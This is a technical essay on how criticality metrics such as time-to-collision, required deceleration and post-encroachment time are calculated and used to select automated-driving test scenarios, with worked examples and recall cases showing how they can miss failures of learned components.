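# Criticality metrics for choosing automated-driving test scenarios, and the learned failures they miss

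## Choosing test scenarios for automated vehicles by how dangerous they look

Scenario-based testing checks an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without a human driver, in a selected set of traffic situations. Developers cannot test every situation a vehicle may meet, so they often choose those that look dangerous. They identify these with criticality metrics, formulas that estimate how close a situation is to a crash. The best known is time-to-collision (TTC), the time until two road users would touch if both kept moving as a simple motion model predicts. Another is required deceleration, the constant braking needed to avoid the predicted collision.

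Both measures use positions, speeds and accelerations. But much of the software in a present-day ADS consists of models trained on data, and such a model can fail on an odd-looking object or a bank of smoke even when every position and speed in the scene is normal. Choosing test cases by how close they come to a crash might therefore leave out some of the cases in which these systems fail.

### Why developers select at all

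Crashes are rare, which makes them hard to study statistically. Davis, Hourdos and Xiong write in *Outline of a Causal Theory of Traffic Conflicts and Collisions* that researchers may need several years of observation to get a usable count even of multi-vehicle crashes at busy city intersections, where such crashes are fairly frequent. Naturalistic driving studies, which use instrumented cars to record people on their everyday trips, also typically capture few crashes. In a report for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, Guo, Klauer and colleagues therefore examine near-crashes as a substitute.

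Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2022) point out in their review, *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving*, that if a safety argument for automated vehicles counts only accidents as unsafe events, it rests on a very small sample with large statistical variance. Counting near misses enlarges the sample. Critical situations are also rare on test drives, and finding them by hand in the recordings is tedious. A recording of an hour behind another car on a dry motorway takes up a lot of storage, but an engineer learns almost nothing about emergencies from it.

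Developers extract or construct short traffic scenarios and test on those, often in simulation, where they can repeat a scenario a thousand times with small changes. Harder scenarios are not always better, because a crash that no driver could have avoided reveals little about the system being tested. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, a 2025 paper on what such tests can establish, describes a conflict between pushing a system to its limits and avoiding the wrongful rejection of a good one.

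### Scenes, scenarios and criticality

A scene is the traffic situation at one instant, and a scenario is a sequence of scenes over time. For example, one scene might include a child standing at the kerb, and the scenario would also include the child stepping out, the car braking and both moving on.

Westhofen and colleagues define criticality as "the combined risk of the involved actors when the traffic situation is continued". Because this risk covers everyone involved, a scene can be critical when a cyclist is in danger, even if the robotaxi's passengers are safe. Criticality also depends on what happens next, so computing it requires assumptions about how the road users will move.

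A scene-level criticality metric is a function, which the review writes as κ, that takes a scene S at a time t and returns a value κ(S, t) on a fixed scale. The scale is usually the real numbers with plus and minus infinity added. TTC, for example, is infinite whenever the motion model predicts no contact. A scenario-level metric assesses a whole sequence in retrospect, for instance by taking the lowest TTC that occurred in it.

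No single formula covers all of criticality. Westhofen and colleagues list spatial, temporal, dynamical, perceptual and environmental circumstances that affect it, and find that most metrics account for only some of these. Their review treats every traffic participant as a black box and leaves out measures of how well a perception component works, which it puts in a separate class. That limit is sensible for a review, but it means that the metrics in the catalogue score the traffic around the vehicle and don't measure whether the vehicle's software interprets that traffic correctly.

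Other writers treat dangerous and unfamiliar scenarios as the same thing. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) defines a safety-critical scenario as one in which the test vehicle causes or nearly causes a collision, or needs an extreme manoeuvre to avoid one. It gives "corner case", "long-tail event" and "out-of-distribution scenario" as other names for the same thing. But an out-of-distribution scenario is one unlike the training data, and it can occur with nothing near the car and no need to brake hard. Whether the two kinds of scenario coincide is an empirical question, but the definition assumes that they do.

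### From traffic conflicts to automated driving

Criticality measures are older than automated vehicles. In 1967 General Motors Research Laboratories developed a way to judge the safety of an intersection without waiting for accidents, and Perkins and Harris popularized it with work published the following year. Glennon and Thorson (1975) describe the procedure in *Evaluation of the Traffic Conflicts Technique*. Two observers parked 100 to 300 feet from the intersection and watched one approach at a time in fifteen-minute samples, one counting "conflicts" and the other counting traffic. A conflict was either a traffic violation or an evasive action, which observers identified by brake lights or a forced lane change. The manual had more than 20 criteria for the different kinds of conflict.

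Traffic violations counted even when no other vehicle was nearby, so a driver who ran a red light at an empty crossing was recorded. The time-based measures that came next cannot register such an offence because they require two objects on a collision course. This omission matters again when robotaxis start driving past stopped school buses.

Hayward (1972), in *Near-miss determination through use of a scale of danger*, replaced the observer's judgement with a measurement of the time left until two vehicles would collide. This time falls during an encounter, reaches a minimum and rises again once somebody brakes or swerves. Hayward used the minimum to measure how near the miss had been. In Sweden, Hydén and others instead used the time left when evasive action began, and in early urban work they called a conflict serious if it was below 1.5 seconds. In 1978, Allen and colleagues dealt with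 crossing traffic, where the paths of two vehicles often intersect but the vehicles would not be at the crossing point at the same time.

Conflicts predicted crashes somewhat. When the US Federal Highway Administration tried the General Motors technique in three states, the correlation between conflicts and accidents was 0.458 over the combined sample of 392, which means conflicts accounted for about a fifth of the variation in accidents. Glennon and Thorson added that heavy traffic raises both counts and could produce much of the correlation by itself. Davis and colleagues cite later studies, from the 1980s, in which crashes rose with conflicts at some places, fell as conflicts rose at others, and showed no relation to them elsewhere.

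One explanation starts from an identity that Hauer proposed in 1982:

expected crashes = number of conflicts × crash-to-conflict ratio

People nearly always avoid a crash, even in serious conflicts. For the Swedish serious conflicts, with less than a second and a half to spare, estimates were on the order of one crash per 100,000 conflicts.

Davis and colleagues built a small causal model to show what the ratio depends on. Each set of background conditions has a smallest evasive action that prevents a crash, such as braking at a certain strength, and the driver crashes if they do less. The size of this action gives a natural scale of severity. Both mild and severe conflicts can lead to crashes, and how many come from each depends on how often drivers do less than the required action.

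Attentive drivers rarely fail to brake gently for something in plain view, so mild conflicts seldom turn into crashes and ranking situations by severity works fairly well. Drivers looking at their phones are an exception. Automated-driving software that has not registered an obstacle does not brake for it at all. A situation that needed only light braking can then end in a crash as surely as one that needed full braking, so severity no longer predicts which situations will lead to crashes.

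Westhofen and colleagues note that researchers designed traditional metrics such as TTC mainly to analyse human behaviour, and they urge great care in adapting them to automated driving. On their companion site, *Criticality Metrics for Automated Vehicles*, they call a detailed analysis of the application at hand mandatory. TTC is still among the measures that current studies use to judge their generated scenarios, according to *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025).

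### What developers do with the score

Developers use criticality metrics throughout the development of an automated driving system (ADS), from the planner's objective function to the pass criteria for tests. Three of these uses affect which situations they test and how much each result counts.

The simplest method is to filter recorded drives. A developer runs a metric over the recordings, keeps the stretches with alarming values and builds a catalogue of scenarios from them. Sensitivity, the share of truly critical situations that the metric flags at a given threshold, matters most here because nobody will look again at the discarded stretches. Westhofen and colleagues think it unlikely that a catalogue filtered by time to collision (TTC) alone contains every critical scenario, even on motorways, where TTC works best.

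A metric can also guide a search. A program runs a simulated scenario, reads the score, changes some parameters and repeats, always moving towards worse scores. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* gives typical changes: bring the surrounding obstacles closer, slow the vehicle in front, or speed up the one that might cross. None of these changes alters what an obstacle looks like to a camera.

In importance sampling, testers run rare dangerous cases more often than they occur on the road, then give each result a smaller weight so that the total still estimates the real-world rate. This greatly reduces the amount of simulation needed if the testers have guessed correctly where the danger lies, but a failure in a region they assumed was safe may hardly appear in the sample.

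### Learned components and their failures

An ADS does roughly three jobs. Perception turns camera, radar and lidar (laser scanner) data into an object list, which gives the position and speed of each road user and obstacle around the vehicle. Prediction estimates where each of them will be over the next few seconds. Planning picks a path and a speed. Some developers merge several of these jobs into one neural network.

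Engineers can write any of the three by hand, as rules. To build a learned component, they instead show a model many examples and adjust its internal numbers until its outputs are right. The model usually handles situations like the examples well. For a situation unlike them, engineers have no written rule to look up to find out what it will do.

We use "learned failure" to mean a wrong output from a component trained on data (perception, prediction or planning) that leads to unsafe driving. If a model mistakes a van for a truck but the vehicle still drives safely, the error is not a learned failure.

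A situation is kinematically benign if its positions, speeds and accelerations give no sign of danger on the metric in use. A different metric may flag the same situation as dangerous. Every collision becomes critical just before impact, so the label describes the situation earlier, when the software could still have dealt with it easily or when a tester was deciding whether to run it.

A December 2023 incident in Phoenix nearly has both properties. A tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so it stuck out into the next lane. A driverless Waymo robotaxi came up from behind and touched it. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both contacts happened at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo stated that its software may have predicted the pickup's motion incorrectly.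 At such speeds, light braking would have been enough to avoid contact for most of the approach, so required deceleration would have stayed low until shortly before contact.

This may not have been a learned failure. The report describes a wrong prediction but doesn't state whether a trained model or a hand-written rule made it, and it lists the cause of the defect as "NR" (not reported).

Public recall records usually leave the cause of a failure unclear. A manufacturer that recalls a product files a Part 573 defect report with NHTSA, and the form has a line for the cause. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), on collisions with gates and chains, that line reads "NR", and Waymo's description of the defect doesn't specify whether the system failed to detect the object or failed to respond to it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers cars that drove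 into motorway construction zones. Waymo wrote there that the system had wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, which would be a planning fault, "and/or" had failed to recognise the zone, which would be a perception fault. The line for the cause is empty in that report, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on flooded roads, and in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), which Waymo's competitor Zoox filed on heavy smoke.

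One exception is NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029*, on vehicles edging out of driveways, in which Zoox did fill in the line. It wrote that above 40 mph its car might make an "inaccurately confident prediction" of what the other vehicle would do. This is about as specific as these filings get, but it does not identify the predictor as a trained model. Other recalls suggest causes partly outside the models. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which followed a collision with a utility pole, defines the affected cars by their map version as well as their software version.

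A crash in a harmless-looking situation may therefore show that a criticality metric missed the danger without showing that a learned component caused the crash. Anyone who knows the positions and speeds can work out whether a given metric would have flagged the situation. Tracing the fault to a learned component requires evidence from inside the software, which companies rarely publish. For example, a car could hit a chain because of a badly trained network or because of a hand-written rule that discards thin objects.

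Learned driving systems may fail in situations that criticality metrics score as harmless, but not every well-known crash fits this pattern. The first seconds of the 2023 crash in which a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco score as highly critical on any of the usual metrics. The suspicion has to be tested case by case against recall filings, crash reconstructions, fleet data and experiments.

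## How time-to-collision, required deceleration and related measures are calculated

A criticality metric starts from a list of road users with their positions, speeds and sizes, and sometimes their accelerations. It combines these with a motion model, which is a rule for predicting where they will be over the next few seconds. The simplest model assumes that they all keep their current speed and heading. Westhofen and colleagues also list models for cars that turn at a steady rate, and one that treats each tyre separately and needs 36 numbers to describe one vehicle. Even that model includes only mechanics, so it predicts the same future for a parked lorry whether its side is plain white or carries a photograph of an empty road.

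### Time-to-collision

Time-to-collision (TTC) works best for one car following another in the same lane. The usual version assumes that both keep their present speeds:

TTC = d / Δv if Δv is above zero, otherwise TTC = ∞

Here d is the gap between the bumpers in metres, and Δv is the closing speed, the follower's speed minus the leader's. Time-to-collision is measured in seconds, and a lower value means a more critical situation. *Modeling driver's evasive behavior during safety-critical lane changes* (2022) explicitly defines it as infinite when the follower is no faster than the leader, because the gap never closes.

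This is the simplest case. The general definition that Westhofen and colleagues give works for any two road users and any motion model.

A low TTC may matter less if it lasts only a moment. Time-exposed TTC therefore measures the total time that a vehicle's TTC is below a target value, and time-integrated TTC adds up the shortfall over that time. With a target of 1.5 s, two seconds at a TTC of 1 s give an exposed time of 2 s and an integrated value of 0.5 s × 2 s = 1 s².

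Constant speed is a poor assumption when the car in front is braking. Wang, Popp and Winner (2022), in *Acceleration-Based Collision Criticality Metric for Holistic Online Safety Assessment in Automated Driving*, describe an "enhanced" TTC that includes relative deceleration. If the leader brakes harder than the follower by an amount b, then

enhanced TTC = (√(Δv² + 2bd) − Δv) / b

With a gap of 25 m and a closing speed of 10 m/s, ordinary TTC is 2.5 s. If the leader is also braking at 3 m/s² and the follower isn't, enhanced TTC is 1.9 s. The enhanced formula is wrong when the leader would stop before the collision, because it keeps applying the deceleration after the leader has stopped and so treats it as reversing towards the follower.

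### Required deceleration

Suppose that the leader drives on steadily and the follower brakes at a constant rate a. The closing speed falls to zero after Δv/a seconds, and in that time the gap shrinks by Δv²/(2a). The follower just avoids contact if that distance equals the gap, so the smallest sufficient braking is

a_req = Δv² / (2d)

Road-safety researchers also call required deceleration the deceleration rate to avoid a crash (DRAC). It uses the same two inputs as TTC and is measured in metres per second squared, and higher values are worse. If the vehicle ahead is also braking, Wang and colleagues add its deceleration to the result.

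The two measures are closely related. Since d equals Δv × TTC, substituting for d gives

a_req = Δv / (2 × TTC)

If two cars have the same TTC, the one closing more slowly therefore needs less braking. At a TTC of 1.4 s, a car closing at 20 m/s needs to decelerate at 7.1 m/s², which is close to an emergency stop. A car closing at 3.58 m/s (8 mph) needs 1.3 m/s², about what a driver uses when braking gently for a red light.

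*A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* (2024) presents several related measures side by side. TTC relates the gap to the closing speed, DRAC relates it to the square of the closing speed, and the proportion of stopping distance relates it to the square of the follower's own speed.

### A car ahead and a pole ahead

Two cases show how much this matters. In one, a car is closing at 10 m/s on another car 25 m ahead:

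TTC = 25 / 10 = 2.5 s

a_req = 10² / (2 × 25) = 2.0 m/s²

In the other, a car is rolling at 8 mph towards a pole 5 m ahead:

TTC = 5 / 3.58 = 1.4 s

a_req = 3.58² / (2 × 5) = 1.3 m/s²

The pole is more urgent by TTC but the car is more urgent by required deceleration, so which scene a tester keeps, if they can keep only one, depends on the formula they use.

Now suppose the tester flags everything that needs a deceleration of at least 3.5 m/s². The car approaching the pole doesn't need to brake that hard until it is 1.8 m away. A fixed deceleration limit works like a TTC limit that is lower at lower closing speeds. At 3.5 m/s², the equivalent TTC limit is 1.4 s for a car closing at 10 m/s, but only 0.5 s for the car approaching the pole.

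If the car does hit the pole, the required deceleration, Δv²/(2d), eventually exceeds the threshold for flagging the scene, because it grows without limit as the gap goes to zero. But if a safety driver brakes hard with 2 m to go, it peaks at 3.2 m/s², which is too low to flag the scene even though the software was about to drive into the pole.

Required deceleration isn't wrong about the pole. Light braking from 5 m really would have been enough, if the software had braked.

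Required deceleration also depends on the assumed reaction time. If the follower takes half a second to start braking, the gap first shrinks by Δv × 0.5 s, and the required deceleration rises to 2.5 m/s² for the car and 2.0 m/s² for the pole. With a one-second delay, the values are 3.3 and 4.5 m/s², so the pole becomes the worse of the two on this measure too. The ranking can therefore reverse because of an assumption that a reader of the final score may never see.

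A related measure, deceleration to safety time, is the deceleration the follower needs to keep a reserve distance from the leader, equal to the leader's speed multiplied by a chosen number of seconds. For a stationary obstacle such as a pole, the reserve distance is zero, so the measure equals required deceleration and adds no safety margin.

TTC has the opposite weakness at low speed. If a driver brakes at exactly the required rate and stops with the bumpers just touching, required deceleration stays constant while the closing speed falls. By the identity above, TTC therefore falls to zero, even though there is no crash. Ordinary queueing looks a little like this, which is one reason a low TTC can be harmless. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) notes that many events with a TTC below 1.5 s resolve safely, and that researchers don't agree on which threshold means danger, except at the very lowest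 values.

Using the lowest TTC in a scenario has another drawback, which Wang and colleagues derive in an appendix. When the leader drives at a constant speed and the follower brakes, TTC stops falling only once the follower's deceleration reaches Δv²/d, which is twice the required deceleration. For the two cars, TTC would reach its minimum at 2.5 s if the follower were already braking at 4 m/s² at that point, although 2 m/s² would be enough to avoid a collision. The minimum therefore occurs when the driver already has the situation under control, after the most dangerous part of the encounter.

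### Brake threat number, steering and time-to-brake

Needing 2 m/s² is unremarkable on dry asphalt and may be hopeless on ice. The brake threat number includes this by dividing the required braking by the braking available:

BTN = a_req / a_max

When the score is 1 or above, braking alone cannot prevent the collision that the motion model predicts. The two-car example scores 0.25 if 8 m/s² of braking is available. On ice that allows only 1.5 m/s², the same positions and speeds give a score of 1.33. The score therefore depends on the value used for a_max, and a car that has misjudged the road surface will get that value wrong.

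The steer threat number is the equivalent measure for swerving. For a car with no sideways motion yet, the lateral acceleration needed to get around an obstacle is 2y/TTC², where y is the sideways distance it must move. Closing speed affects this only through TTC, so a slow approach requires as much lateral acceleration as a fast one with the same TTC and y.

Time-to-brake is the time left before the driver must start braking. More exactly, it is the latest moment at which a given braking manoeuvre still avoids the collision. For a steady leader and maximum braking it works out as

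TTB = TTC − Δv / (2 × a_max)

If it is already too late to avoid the collision by braking, Westhofen and colleagues set the time-to-brake to minus infinity. A corresponding time can be calculated for steering or accelerating. Time-to-react is the largest value among the available manoeuvres, because a driver needs only one of them to avoid the collision.

The table below gives the results of these formulas for both cases, assuming 8 m/s² of available braking, cars 1.9 m wide, a pole 0.3 m wide and each obstacle directly ahead.

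| Measure | Car: 25 m ahead, closing at 10 m/s | Pole: 5 m ahead, closing at 3.58 m/s | More critical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 2.5 s | 1.4 s | Pole |
| Required deceleration | 2.0 m/s² | 1.3 m/s² | Car |
| Brake threat number | 0.25 | 0.16 | Car |
| Required lateral acceleration | 0.6 m/s² | 1.1 m/s² | Pole |
| Time-to-brake | 1.9 s | 1.2 s | Pole |

The pole ranks first on measures of time and second on measures of braking effort. But its time-to-brake is still more than a second. Westhofen and colleagues cite target values for time-to-brake of 0.4 to 1 s, depending on the use, and none of these would flag the pole at 5 m.

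Time-to-brake can also change abruptly. It is finite only when the motion model predicts a collision, and a small change in the other vehicle's heading can remove that prediction. The score then jumps from a critical value to infinity within one time step, although the real danger has hardly changed.

### Crossing paths

This problem is much worse at intersections. Two vehicles collide only if they are in the same place at the same time, and this rarely happens exactly when both are assumed to keep a constant speed.

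A northbound car is 20 m from the point where two paths cross, travelling at 10 m/s, and an eastbound car is 33 m from the same point, travelling at 15 m/s. They will reach it after 2.0 and 2.2 seconds. If the software treats each car as a single point, the points never coincide and TTC is infinite, even though a crash is almost certain.

Giving the cars a length and width helps. If each is 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide, the northbound car blocks the eastbound car's path from 1.9 to 2.5 seconds from now. The eastbound car arrives after 2.1 seconds, so TTC becomes 2.1 seconds. But if the eastbound car is travelling at 11 m/s, it arrives after 2.9 seconds and TTC is infinite again, even though the cars miss each other by less than 0.4 seconds.

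*From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes two-dimensional versions of time-to-collision (TTC) that predict each vehicle's footprint, taking into account its heading and acceleration, and return the earliest time at which the footprints overlap. The familiar formula for one car following another is a special case, and its values can differ substantially from the two-dimensional ones. Two-dimensional TTC also covers turning, crossing and changing lanes, but it is still infinite for a narrow miss.

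Post-encroachment time (PET) deals with the narrow miss directly. An analyst marks out a conflict area, usually the patch of road where two paths cross, and measures the time between one road user leaving it and the other entering:

PET = (time the second road user enters) − (time the first road user leaves)

For the pair that just missed each other, PET is a little under 0.4 s. The calculation uses the observed movements and has no motion model. It can only be done after both have passed through the conflict area, so PET is of no use for emergency braking. *PRISA* (2026), a study of intersections monitored by roadside laser scanners, uses TTC for rear-end conflicts and PET for crossing ones, following the US Federal Highway Administration's conflict-analysis software.

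PET can be applied to one car following another by treating each point on the road as a conflict area. *Integrating Naturalistic Insights in Objective Multi-Vehicle Safety Framework* (2024) shows that PET then becomes the time headway, the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present position. Headway flags tailgating, which TTC cannot do. If a car is 10 m behind another and both are travelling at 30 m/s, the TTC is infinite, but the headway is a third of a second.

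Predictive versions of PET estimate the two arrival times in advance, usually assuming constant speed. For the northbound and eastbound cars at their original speeds, the predicted difference is 0.2 s. A gap that small matters less when the cars are still far from the crossing, because one of them will probably change speed first. A scaled version therefore uses the difference between the squared arrival times. This gives 0.84 s² for arrivals after 2.0 and 2.2 seconds, and about 4 s² for arrivals after 10.0 and 10.2 seconds. For urban intersections, Westhofen and colleagues describe a combined measure that uses the required acceleration when this scaled value is below 3 s² and zero otherwise.

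Recent assessments of automated vehicles still rely on these measures. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) uses PET for intersections, roundabouts and encounters with pedestrians and cyclists, and compares the vehicle's actual braking with the required deceleration. It replaces PET and other measures when an oncoming vehicle drifts into the lane, because the automated vehicle should respond by moving sideways.

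### Worst-case motion and reachable sets

Worst-case TTC also avoids spurious infinities, because it doesn't assume that road users keep moving as they are. It is the earliest time at which two road users could collide, considering every trajectory available to each. A common simplification models each vehicle as a circle whose radius grows by the distance the vehicle could gain by accelerating as hard as possible in any direction. A collision counts as possible once the circles touch.

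Worst-case TTC makes nearly all traffic look dangerous. Two cars passing in opposite directions on a country road could collide within a fraction of a second if both drivers swerved. Wang and colleagues recommend the measure for discarding irrelevant recordings, where too many alarms do less harm than too few. Westhofen and colleagues reject it for ranking left turns across traffic because it does not separate harmless passes from close encounters well enough.

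Reachability-based measures extend this idea by computing a road user's reachable set, which is all the places it could get to within a given time, and checking whether the vehicle's planned path enters that set. A stochastic version splits the set into cells, estimates how likely the road user is to be in each, and adds up the probabilities of overlap to get a chance of collision. A car that could physically cross the central line but is very unlikely to do so therefore adds little to the total.

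These methods take more computing time. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) rules out one approach for practical use because it needs more than 200 seconds of calculation beforehand. Some also indicate danger for too long. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026), a measure of evasive effort that used reachable sets to calculate collision time stayed high after both vehicles had stopped.

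Worst-case measures would cover a driver who suddenly does something foolish. They cover a pole less well, because its reachable set contains only its current position. Any worst-case behaviour must then come from the automated vehicle itself, but most of these methods either treat its planned path as known or assume it makes the best available response.

### Measures that include severity

Westhofen and colleagues define criticality as a combined risk, and a crash at 50 mph is worse than one at 5 mph. Some measures therefore multiply closeness to a crash by an estimate of the harm.

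The usual estimate of a collision's severity is delta-v, the change in a vehicle's speed during the collision. For two vehicles moving along the same line, it is their closing speed multiplied by the other vehicle's share of the total mass. Two equally heavy cars with a closing speed of 10 m/s each have a delta-v of 5 m/s. A formula by Joksch gives the probability of a fatality as roughly (delta-v / 31.74)⁴, with delta-v in metres per second. At 5 m/s the probability is about 0.06 per cent, and doubling delta-v makes it sixteen times as large.

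The crash index multiplies an acceleration-based TTC by a severity estimate based on speed. The conflict index combines PET with energy:

CI = α × ΔK / e^(β × PET)

ΔK is the kinetic energy that the collision would release, α is the share of it that reaches the passengers, and β sets how quickly the estimated collision probability falls as PET grows. Researchers must fit α and β to local conditions. The pedestrian risk index multiplies the square of the predicted impact speed by the shortfall in stopping time and sums the product over the whole conflict.

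Weighting scores by severity is right for ranking injuries. For finding software faults, it further marks down slow approaches, which required deceleration already scores as mild. The 8 mph approach to a pole would probably do little more than bend some metal, so a severity-weighted score puts it near the bottom of the list. Yet it is a useful warning, because a perception model that misses a pole at 8 mph may miss the next one at 30 mph.

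### Comparisons on traffic data

Wang and colleagues designed an acceleration-based metric to try to get around the limits of measures that consider only one manoeuvre. It calculates the braking or steering needed for each way out of a situation: staying in lane, moving left, moving right or abandoning a lane change. The score is the smallest of these values, so a driver closing fast on a lorry scores low if the next lane is free.

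The new metric was tested on highD, a set of drone recordings from six stretches of German motorway with more than 110,500 vehicles and 44,500 km of driving. A first filter removed every scene in which TTC stayed above a warning level, equal to the reaction time plus Δv/(2 × a_max), which left only the scenes in which time-to-brake fell below the reaction time. Of the 111 scenarios that remained, only seven exceeded the earlier literature's threshold of 3.4 m/s² on the new metric.

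In one scenario TTC fell to 0.09 s, but the driver was already moving smoothly into a free lane and the new metric never rose above 0.82 m/s². In another, the new metric reached 3.71 m/s² as the leader moved out of the lane and the follower accelerated, while TTC never fell below 0.98 s. Wang and colleagues count this as a critical scene that TTC missed, but the 1.5 s threshold that the Swedish researchers used for a serious conflict would have caught it.

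The abstract claims higher precision and recall than TTC. Precision is the share of flagged scenes that are truly critical, and recall, or sensitivity, is the share of critical scenes that are flagged. The paper reports no figure for either, and it describes no independent labels of which scenes were critical. Recall would be hard to establish on these data anyway, because the TTC filter had already removed any scenes that TTC missed completely. The result does support the narrower claim that TTC flags many motorway scenes in which a collision is easy to avoid.

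In *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) test the measures against a better standard, real crashes and near-crashes from two American naturalistic driving studies, the 100-Car study and the larger SHRP2. They took 180 dangerous sequences and 129 safe ones from the 100-Car study, and also tested on crashes from SHRP2. They loosened each measure's threshold until it caught at least 90 per cent of the dangerous sequences, then checked what share of its warnings was correct.

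| Measure | Precision at 90% recall, 100-Car | Precision at 90% recall, SHRP2 crashes | Average warning time, SHRP2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional TTC | 65.4% | 0.0% | 1.8 s |
| Time advantage (predicted gap at a crossing point) | 98.1% | 75.6% | 0.8 s |
| Emergency index (evasive braking needed) | 97.3% | 70.2% | 2.1 s |
| GSSM (how unusually tight the spacing is) | 97.2% | 93.7% | 2.6 s |
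| Li and colleagues' learned score | 99.4% | 93.7% | 6.0 s |

The warning times come from a separate calculation, at thresholds where at least 90 per cent of warnings were correct.

Two-dimensional TTC has a precision of 65 per cent on the 100-Car sequences, only slightly better than the 58 per cent or so that would come from flagging every sequence, since 180 of the 309 are dangerous. Its precision rises to 99.3 per cent when it has to catch only 80 per cent of the dangerous sequences, so most of the false alarms come from loosening the threshold to catch the rest. On the SHRP2 crashes, its precision is zero even at the 80 per cent recall target. This would happen if TTC were infinite throughout more than a fifth of the crashes, because no finite threshold could then reach the target.

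These results call for caution because Li and colleagues developed the learned score themselves and trained it on 100-Car events, though not on SHRP2. They also excluded hard braking from the safe 100-Car sequences, which makes those sequences easier to tell from dangerous ones. People were driving in both studies, so the comparison shows how well the measures anticipate human crashes, in which drivers usually see a hazard late and then react to it. We can't infer from this how the same measures would rank the mistakes of a trained perception model.

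Yan, Feng and colleagues, in *Safety Metrics Assessment Using Logged Vehicle Trajectory Data*, compared measures without relying on human judgements of danger. They replayed each scene with the other vehicle moving as it had in the log, and calculated whether the subject vehicle still had any manoeuvre that would avoid a crash. A good metric should raise an alarm by the time the last such manoeuvre disappears. They have shown this on only three simulated scenes, so the results illustrate how measures fail but provide little evidence of how often.

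One study compared TTC, with an alarm below 1 s, with two measures based on motion planning. The PEGASUS metric, from a German research project, finds the least demanding path for the subject vehicle, assuming that other vehicles hold their course. MPrISM assumes that the other driver tries to cause a crash and the subject vehicle does its best to avoid it.

MPrISM was the only metric to raise a false alarm during an ordinary overtaking manoeuvre, but it was also the only one to give the alarm in time in the next scene, where a car cut in and caused a crash. TTC missed the danger because the other car was not yet in the same lane and so didn't count as a leader. The PEGASUS metric missed it because its calculation assumed that the car would go straight on.

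In the last scene, both cars moved into the same lane and collided, and all three measures failed. TTC predicted no collision because the lead car was the faster of the two. MPrISM failed because it represented each car as a single circle that left out the corners. The study assumed perfect perception, which Yan and colleagues list among its limitations, so the measures missed crashes even though they were calculated from exact positions.

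### Alarm, low score, infinity or no value

Before a scene goes wrong, a measure can give any of four results. It may raise an alarm, as MPrISM did for the car cutting in. It may return a finite value on the safe side of the threshold, like the 1.3 m/s² for the pole at 5 m. It may return infinity, as TTC does for the two cars that pass within four tenths of a second of each other. Or it may be undefined, as PET is when the second driver stops short of the conflict area and as TTC is when a car has nothing to collide with.

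Software often treats an undefined value as a safe one. For example, a program that checks whether time-to-collision (TTC) is below 1.5 s will usually return "false" when TTC is undefined, and so group the scene with the safe ones. *Method for Comparison of Surrogate Safety Measures in Multi-Vehicle Scenarios* (2023) treats TTC as undefined when two vehicles are not on a collision course, whereas Westhofen and colleagues set it to infinity. The 2023 paper uses the inverse, Δv/d, because undefined values cannot be compared. For required deceleration, it follows the usual convention of entering zero when there is no collision course. That zero means only that the motion model predicted no contact, but it can be mistaken for a measurement of perfect safety.

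A tester who worries about slow approaches can lower the deceleration threshold to 1 m/s², which catches the pole but also adds a great many scenes of people braking for traffic lights. Lowering the threshold won't find scenes scored as infinite or undefined, so for those the tester has to change the motion model or use a different measure.

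## Filtering recorded drives and steering simulations with a criticality score

A stricter threshold leaves the tester fewer scenes to look through but throws more away. Following a recording from the test drive to the test catalogue helps show the consequences.

Suppose a fleet records several hundred hours of driving, and a program cuts the recordings into 20-second clips. The program computes a criticality metric ten times a second, so each clip has 200 values. To decide which clips to add to a catalogue, the program uses one value per clip, usually the worst, meaning the lowest time-to-collision (TTC) or the highest required deceleration. It adds the clip if that value is worse than a threshold and drops it otherwise.

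*AgentDrive* (2026), a benchmark of driving scenarios generated by language models, sorts simulated episodes in this way. An episode is unsafe if its lowest TTC is under 0.5 s, a near miss if it is under 1 s, and safe otherwise. The benchmark calculates TTC only to the nearest vehicle ahead, which excludes poles.

The worst value doesn't show how long the difficulty lasted. *Mining the Long Tail* (2025) uses criticality scores to choose training data rather than tests. It combines several scores at each moment, including ones for converging paths, closeness to the road edge and the number of road users nearby. It then aggregates them over the whole scenario, so that a long stretch of moderate difficulty counts too.

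The clips that pass the filter become concrete scenarios, in which every speed, position and path is fixed. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) presents such scenarios, made from the highD motorway recordings. A tester can load one into a simulator, have a new software version drive the test car, and replay the other road users' recorded movements.

### Sensitivity and specificity

A filter can drop a critical clip or keep a harmless one. Its sensitivity is the share of critical clips it keeps, and its specificity is the share of harmless clips it drops. The table shows both for an invented set of 10,000 clips, of which 100 are critical.

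| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Critical clips flagged, of 100 | 60 | 95 |
| Harmless clips flagged, of 9,900 | 99 | 990 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 95% |
| Specificity | 99% | 90% |
| Clips to review | 159 | 1,085 |
| Critical clips lost | 40 | 5 |

The loose threshold is better for filtering. The strict one saves reviewers a lot of work but permanently loses 40 critical clips, while a reviewer can reject each of the loose one's almost 900 extra false alarms in under a minute.

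A filter's sensitivity is also hard to measure. With the loose threshold, the program dropped 8,915 clips, five of which were critical. A reviewer who watched a random 500 of the dropped clips would find none of the five about three times out of four, and might conclude that the filter had missed nothing.

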